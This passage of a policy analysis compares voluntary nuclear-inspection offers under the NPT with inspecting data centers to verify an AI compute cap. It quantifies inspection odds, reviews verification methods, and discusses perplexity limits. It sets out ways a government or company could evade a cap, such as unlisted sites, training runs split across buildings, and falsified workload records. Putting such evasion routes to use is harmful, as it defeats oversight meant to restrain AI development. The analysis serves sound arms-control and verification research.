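Germany and Italy still explain the treaty's success in terms of security. In 2026 Germany said it had ratified only after concluding that mutual restraint and collective deterrence served its interests best. Italy (2026) credited NATO's nuclear guarantee with giving member states less reason to build their own nuclear weapons. Both accounts came decades after the events, from governments defending NATO's current nuclear policy, but they are consistent with what West Germany said in 1969.

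Japan was also allied with the United States, and it relied on it for most of its enriched uranium. Since 1971 the US government had been able to stop deliveries abroad if they conflicted with its duties under the NPT, which forbids supplying a non-nuclear-weapon state without safeguards. The foreign ministry's paper recommends joining the treaty to remove the risk that deliveries would be stopped. It also warns that states outside the treaty might lose technical help, and says that India's 1974 nuclear test had made it more urgent to stop further proliferation.

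The same paper calls the NPT "an unequal Treaty that discriminates between nuclear and non-nuclear weapons states". Japan's diplomats thought the country should join anyway.

These documents don't support the claim that the offers were "instrumental", if that means the treaty would have failed without them. The offers were a real but secondary inducement for West Germany, which cared more about Euratom and NATO. They probably mattered less to Japan, and there is little sign that they affected Italy's decision to ratify. Elsewhere in his article, von Baeckmann more modestly calls the offers an "additional inducement" for certain countries, which seems about right.

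### India, Brazil and Argentina

The offers had even less effect on countries that objected mainly to unequal rights. Von Baeckmann wrote in 1988 that efforts to extend safeguards to all civil nuclear activity in the remaining states had stagnated for ten years. Four of the voluntary-offer agreements had taken effect during that decade without persuading those states to accept such safeguards.

India has never joined the treaty. It eventually opened more of its civil industry to the IAEA, but for a different reason. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters lifted their restrictions on civil trade with India, which in return placed a list of civil reactors under permanent safeguards. India kept its weapons, and its military sites stayed closed. The deal gave India access to foreign fuel and reactors, and something close to the position of a nuclear-weapon state, which it had wanted all along.

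Brazil and Argentina had also called the NPT discriminatory, and both had developed enrichment technology outside full international inspection. Their policy changed after military rule ended in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. The new civilian presidents visited each other's sensitive nuclear sites and wound down their countries' rivalry. Both countries accepted inspection of all their nuclear material in their 1991 agreement with the IAEA. They joined the NPT only later, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

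Several motives probably led Brazil and Argentina to accept full inspection: civilian control over programs with military links, trust between the two neighbors, better relations with the United States and access to foreign technology. The American offer is unlikely to have been one of them, because the two countries agreed while the United States was receiving no inspections. According to DTIRP, the IAEA lacked the money to select any American sites between 1990 and 1993, and inspections resumed in 1994.

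Brazil, like Japan, still considered the NPT unfair after joining it. Brazil's 2008 defense strategy ruled out adding to the country's NPT commitments until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on their own disarmament.

### Who would be the West Germany of AI?

Six countries are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in too many ways. West Germany, Japan and Italy were all American allies, and all received other concessions. A better test would be an industrial competitor that had no alliance or special arrangement and was promised only that inspectors would visit its rivals, but none of the six fits that description. The nuclear cases therefore suggest that an offer to open American data centers to inspectors could help alongside other inducements, but they are not evidence that it would work alone.

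No government has yet had to decide whether to ratify a compute cap, so we can only guess which countries would take these roles today. Japan might well object again, since it is an American ally whose companies would have to compete with uninspected American ones. France could object for the same reason, as West Germany did, although it depends less on American protection because it has its own nuclear weapons.

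European governments might also care more about who inspects their own companies than about who inspects Google. The European Union already has an AI Office that oversees the developers of large models. France or Germany could insist that this office carry out inspections in Europe while an international body checked its work, as West Germany insisted on a role for Euratom.

India and Brazil are more likely to object to an AI cap, as India did to the NPT, if it would freeze the current lead. They might accept a cap that would not. India's position on nuclear weapons is therefore not enough to predict its position on AI.

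A government's demands in the negotiations would be better evidence. Japan would be complaining about burden if it asked for inspectors in Texas or lighter inspections in Osaka, and about rights if it asked for permission to train models as large as the biggest American ones. A government can have both complaints. West Germany's 1967 memorandum on the treaty asked that inspections be harmless and that states not be divided into privileged and lesser ones. Japan told the United Nations that the draft lacked an equitable balance on security, disarmament and peaceful nuclear energy, according to the *Cablegram from Mission to the United Nations to Department of External Affairs*. In such cases, it would be more useful to know which demands the government insisted on before it would ratify.

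A country's response would also depend on its plans for computing. A country with no prospect of exceeding the cap would lose little by accepting it, as West Germany lost little by repeating a promise it had made in 1954, but one with a national program close to the limit would give up much more. Such a country might complain about inspectors to avoid admitting that it wants a larger model.

Even if Japan ratified an AI agreement, that might be poor evidence that inspections in the United States had resolved its complaint. The United States controls much of the supply of advanced chips today, as it controlled most of Japan's enriched uranium in 1975, so Japan might join mainly to keep buying Nvidia's chips.

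## Whether inspecting listed data centers could verify a compute cap

If an offer of inspections persuaded Japan to accept a compute cap, the inspectors would still have to find out whether American companies were obeying it, and this would be their main job. The IAEA never had this problem in the nuclear-weapon states, because those states had accepted no limit on their civil material.

### The odds of visiting the right data center

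A hypothetical country has 50 large data centers with 100,000 chips each. Its government lists 40 and leaves the other ten off for national security reasons. International inspectors choose four of the 40 at random and visit each once a year.

If one of the ten unlisted data centers trained a model that exceeded the cap, inspectors would not find the breach by visiting listed sites, however many they visited. A government planning to break the cap would have strong reason to do it at an unlisted one.

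If the breach is at a listed site, the inspectors have some chance of going there. With L listed sites, n inspected sites and d sites breaking the cap, the probability that they visit at least one of the d is

1 − C(L−d, n) / C(L, n)

C(L, n) is the number of ways inspectors can choose n sites from L, and C(L−d, n) is the number of those choices that include no site breaking the cap. Inspectors can choose four sites from 40 in 91,390 ways. If two sites are breaking the cap, 73,815 of those choices miss both, so the inspectors have a 19 percent chance of visiting at least one. Visiting 20 sites instead of four would raise that chance to 76 percent. If only one site is breaking the cap, four visits have a 10 percent chance of including it.

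In 2019 the IAEA inspected one of the 273 American sites on its list. If inspectors visited listed data centers at that rate and one of them was breaching the compute cap, they would have a 0.4 percent chance of visiting it in a given year.

The formula also assumes that inspectors choose sites at random. The IAEA chose American sites for reasons an operator could partly guess, such as advanced technology, and in the 1980s it usually kept inspecting the same sites for about two years. A company that knew which four data centers inspectors were visiting would train its forbidden model at one of the other 36.

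Inspectors who reach the right data center could still miss the breach. If they had an even chance of recognizing it, the 76 percent would fall to about 44 percent, and the 10 percent to 5. They could also come at the wrong time. If a forbidden run lasts 29 days and a selected site gets one day of inspection a year, the run will be under way on that day about 8 percent of the time. Since the site has only a 10 percent chance of being selected, the chance that inspectors are in the building during the run is less than 1 percent.

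Inspectors would do much better with reliable records of earlier months. If they also visited a new random sample of four sites every month, they would have a 72 percent chance of reaching any given site within a year, and they could then use the records to check how its chips had been used. That would take 48 visits a year instead of four.

### One training run in ten buildings

An inspector with accurate records from the right building can also still find nothing wrong. If each chip runs at 40 percent of a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second, 100,000 chips reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a complete record of that month would show that the company had reached the limit but not exceeded it.

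If the company spreads the same run over ten data centers, with 10,000 chips in each, every site performs only 10^25 operations in the 29 days. An inspector who saw everything at one site would see a training run a tenth of the permitted size.

Splitting the run across more sites does make inspectors more likely to visit one that is involved. If ten of the 40 listed sites are taking part and inspectors visit four at random, they have a 70 percent chance of reaching at least one of the ten. But to recognize a breach, they would have to learn that the work there was part of a larger run.

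Companies now have good reason to train a model in one place, because the chips must constantly exchange updates and long-distance links are slow. A cap would give them a reason to split the training across sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that governments or companies evading a ban on large runs would do so covertly, for instance by spreading the training widely. They think inspectors may therefore have to monitor fairly small data centers, and give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that could contribute. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that splitting a run loses very little efficiency, so that their conclusions hold even if splitting becomes easy.

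Inspectors would therefore have to add up computing across sites. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. Each data center keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. (One chip running for one hour is a chip-hour.)

In the invented country, inspectors would need to account for more than 99.8 percent of all chip-hours to be sure that nobody had room for even one forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP in a year. At the speeds above, such a run takes about 69 million chip-hours, and each data center has 72 million in a 30-day month. If inspectors could account for only 90 percent of the hours at each data center, the 7 million left over at any one site would be far too few for a forbidden run, but the 360 million left over across all 50 would be enough for five every month.

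Inspecting only the listed data centers can't verify a compute cap, because the ten unlisted ones have 720 million chip-hours a month that nobody accounts for. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of technical ways to enforce AI agreements, says that inspectors must verify all computing above the compute threshold, which it defines as the amount above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors can't do that if some data centers are left off the list.

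### What inspectors could check

The methods differ widely in how soon anyone could use them.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How much computing a site can do | Usable now, if inspectors can get in |
| Metering power | Roughly how hard the site is working | Usable now for rough estimates |
| Limiting network links | That small groups of chips can't train together | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
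| Reading workload records | What the operator says the chips did | Cloud companies already keep many of these records |
| Re-running part of the work | Whether the records are true | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Searching by satellite | Large sites missing from a declaration | Usable now, but only as a supplement |

Scher and Thiergart say that governments could start counting chips immediately. Inspectors would visit a data center, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates such inspections as established but invasive. It considers video tours, in which an auditor tells staff where to point the camera, nearly as mature and a little less invasive.

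For a cap on training runs, however, a count gives only an upper bound on what the chips could have done.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 technical methods, Ansari (2026) rates power monitoring as deployable now for coarse detection. However, a power meter can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and no published study has measured how often power readings would raise a false alarm. Small training runs can also be hard to detect in a data center's total power use. Training BLOOM, an openly released language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. That is less than 1 percent of what a 20-megawatt data center can draw.

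Software that combines power readings with network traffic and chip activity does better. Ansari cites tests in which it recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy. But the operators in those tests were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tried the software on operators who were disguising their work. It would also show only that a site was training something, which is lawful below the cap.

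**Network links.** Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection would be fast enough to send text to customers but too slow for the updates that chips exchange during a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code, which avoids much of the worry about secrecy. This method would become less reliable if developers learned to train with much less communication between groups of chips.

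*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting everything that crosses a data center's link to the outside world. This seems well suited to a training run split among ten buildings, because the updates would have to travel between them. But the fingerprints are only raw evidence, and someone would still have to establish what the data was for.

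Cloud companies already keep workload records, such as chip-hours, chip types and network use, mainly to bill customers and catch fraud. Ansari notes that these records cover only one provider at a time, so a customer could split a run among several companies. They also miss data centers that a company owns and uses itself, which matters a great deal when the suspect is the model's developer. An operator could also falsify the records.

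To test the records, inspectors can re-run a sample of the recorded work. If an operator claims that a group of chips spent Tuesday afternoon on a small model, running the same code on the same data should produce the same result. This works best if inspectors sample chip-hours from the whole country rather than from a few buildings. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 0.16 percent of the invented country's chip-hours in a year. If inspectors drew 1,900 chip-hours at random from all 50 data centers, they would have a 95 percent chance of hitting at least one that belonged to the run, even if the run were split over ten buildings.

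In practice each check would take more than one chip-hour, because a chip's work in a training run depends on data from thousands of others. Inspectors would also need the company's code and data, so the re-run would have to take place in a data center that both governments trusted not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Baker, Kulp and colleagues write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that researchers still need tests to catch code and data designed to pass a re-run while hiding the real work.

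A tamper-proof meter on each chip would reduce the need for re-runs. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters that track operations, but the company built them for debugging, and someone who controls the chip's built-in software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so the meters would be common between 2032 and 2034 if work began now. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one type of add-on device, a guarded processor fitted to existing chips, in less than two years. In April 2026, Ansari still classed this kind of metering as needing more research.

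Infrared satellite images can reveal the heat from an undeclared data center. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images a supplement to stronger methods, and Harack and colleagues say that outside observation like this shows only the broad outlines of a country's investment in computing and power. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory, because few companies make them and a hidden data center may be hard to spot.

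Under a voluntary offer, even a perfect satellite search would be of little use. If the search found one of the hypothetical country's ten unlisted data centers, the government could reply that it was never obliged to list that site.

### How close verification is

Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programs and staff interviews among the options that need the least preparation, but warn that their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A more confident article in AI Frontiers compares hiding a training run from resident inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic control noticing. That is plausible for a company whose employees could report the run to their own government, but less so if the government is running the project with staff it has vetted. The American nuclear agreement limits routine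 inspection to records and strategic points, so negotiators who copied it would have to add a right to question staff.

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until research makes substantial progress. Ansari finds that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature.

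Scher and Thiergart sound more hopeful, concluding that governments could probably verify many AI agreements even if they needed to do so very soon. They agree that most technical methods need years of work, but they assume strong political support and think that physical access to data centers can often substitute for missing technology. A voluntary offer is weakest on physical access, because the host can keep a site closed.

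### The argument over what to limit

Even a perfectly verified compute cap helps only if compute is the right thing to limit. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) proposed that companies instead compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity.

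Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that the company's own figures, published by its chief scientist, Pachocki, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7, and wants developers to agree on a limit they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor what their models do.

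That limit might come up soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the newer rate, the score would fall from 0.8 to 0.7 in about eight months.

OpenAI's leaders endorsed the idea on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

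Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own curve, but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. The score covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Kaplan argues that the score therefore misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

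The choice of units can also distort comparisons between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in a LessWrong post, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, that Anthropic's models break text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's. Each piece is then easier to predict, so a comparison per piece would make Anthropic look closer to the limit than it is. Measuring per character would fix this.

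Kaplan also said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Even a perfectly enforced cap of 10^26 operations would therefore have allowed most of them. In Kaplan's account, better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing to recent progress, although computing is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

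backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post written the next day, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computing. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much computing the most dangerous abilities need. Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, so the strongest ones may have used more.

Negotiators could respond by lowering the cap, but this would make inspection harder. With a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the hypothetical data center could complete a forbidden run in under three days, and a site with only 10,000 chips could do it in a month. With the 10^24 cap in the recent treaty drafts, 1,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in a month. Inspectors would have far more sites to cover and much less time to catch a run in progress. Negotiators would also have to lower the cap again as algorithms improved.

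A perplexity limit would handle better algorithms more naturally than a compute cap, because a model's score reflects improvements however the developer achieved them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who, for this reason, considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, though perhaps still not the right one. But inspectors can't learn a model's perplexity from its chips or electricity use. They have to run the model on text it has never seen and make sure the company hasn't given them a weaker model to test. An offer to open data centers would not by itself provide access to the models. Inspectors would still need to account for compute, because they can't test a model they don't know exists.

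In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would limit the computing that companies use to make their models more capable, but not the computing they use for safety research. Inspectors would therefore have to judge the purpose of each large computation as well as its size. Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, since they expect companies to relabel some of that work as safety research.

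### Which changes to a voluntary offer would help most

Requiring the government to declare every data center would make the biggest difference. In the invented country, if one of the ten missing data centers were breaching the cap, adding all ten to the list would raise the chance of inspectors visiting it from zero to 8 percent, with the same four visits. That gain is modest, but the legal change is much larger, because an undeclared data center would itself be a violation. A satellite photograph, a shipping record or a whistleblower could expose it, and inspectors wouldn't need to prove what its chips had computed. The government could still ask for lighter access at secret sites, as long as inspectors could count the chips.

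**A ban on withdrawal** comes next. If the government can remove a data center from the list after inspectors choose it, even the 76 percent chance drops to zero whenever the government knows what the inspectors would find. A government that will not give up this right entirely could at least agree to let inspectors count the chips and copy the records before a removal takes effect.

Challenge visits would help with sites that a government had deliberately left out of its declaration. If an intelligence service suspects a particular building, one visit to it could reveal more than 20 random visits. A day's notice would give the operator time to stop the computation and erase its records, but not to move 100,000 chips unnoticed. These visits would work only if governments were willing to request them. No government requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons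 Convention.

Random selection is the easiest change to make because it requires no more access than the host has already offered. It stops a company from planning around the inspectors' habits. On its own it adds little, since four random visits would still miss a single breaching site nine times out of ten. Inspectors would gain more by applying random selection to computing records from every data center.

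With all four changes, inspectors could verify a cap on computing capacity reasonably well using today's methods, because they would mainly need to count chips. To verify a cap on training runs, they would also need trustworthy records from every large site, which may take until the 2030s. This is awkward for negotiators who want to avoid discrimination, because the capacity cap, which inspectors could verify sooner, would preserve the American lead if it held each country to the chips it already has.
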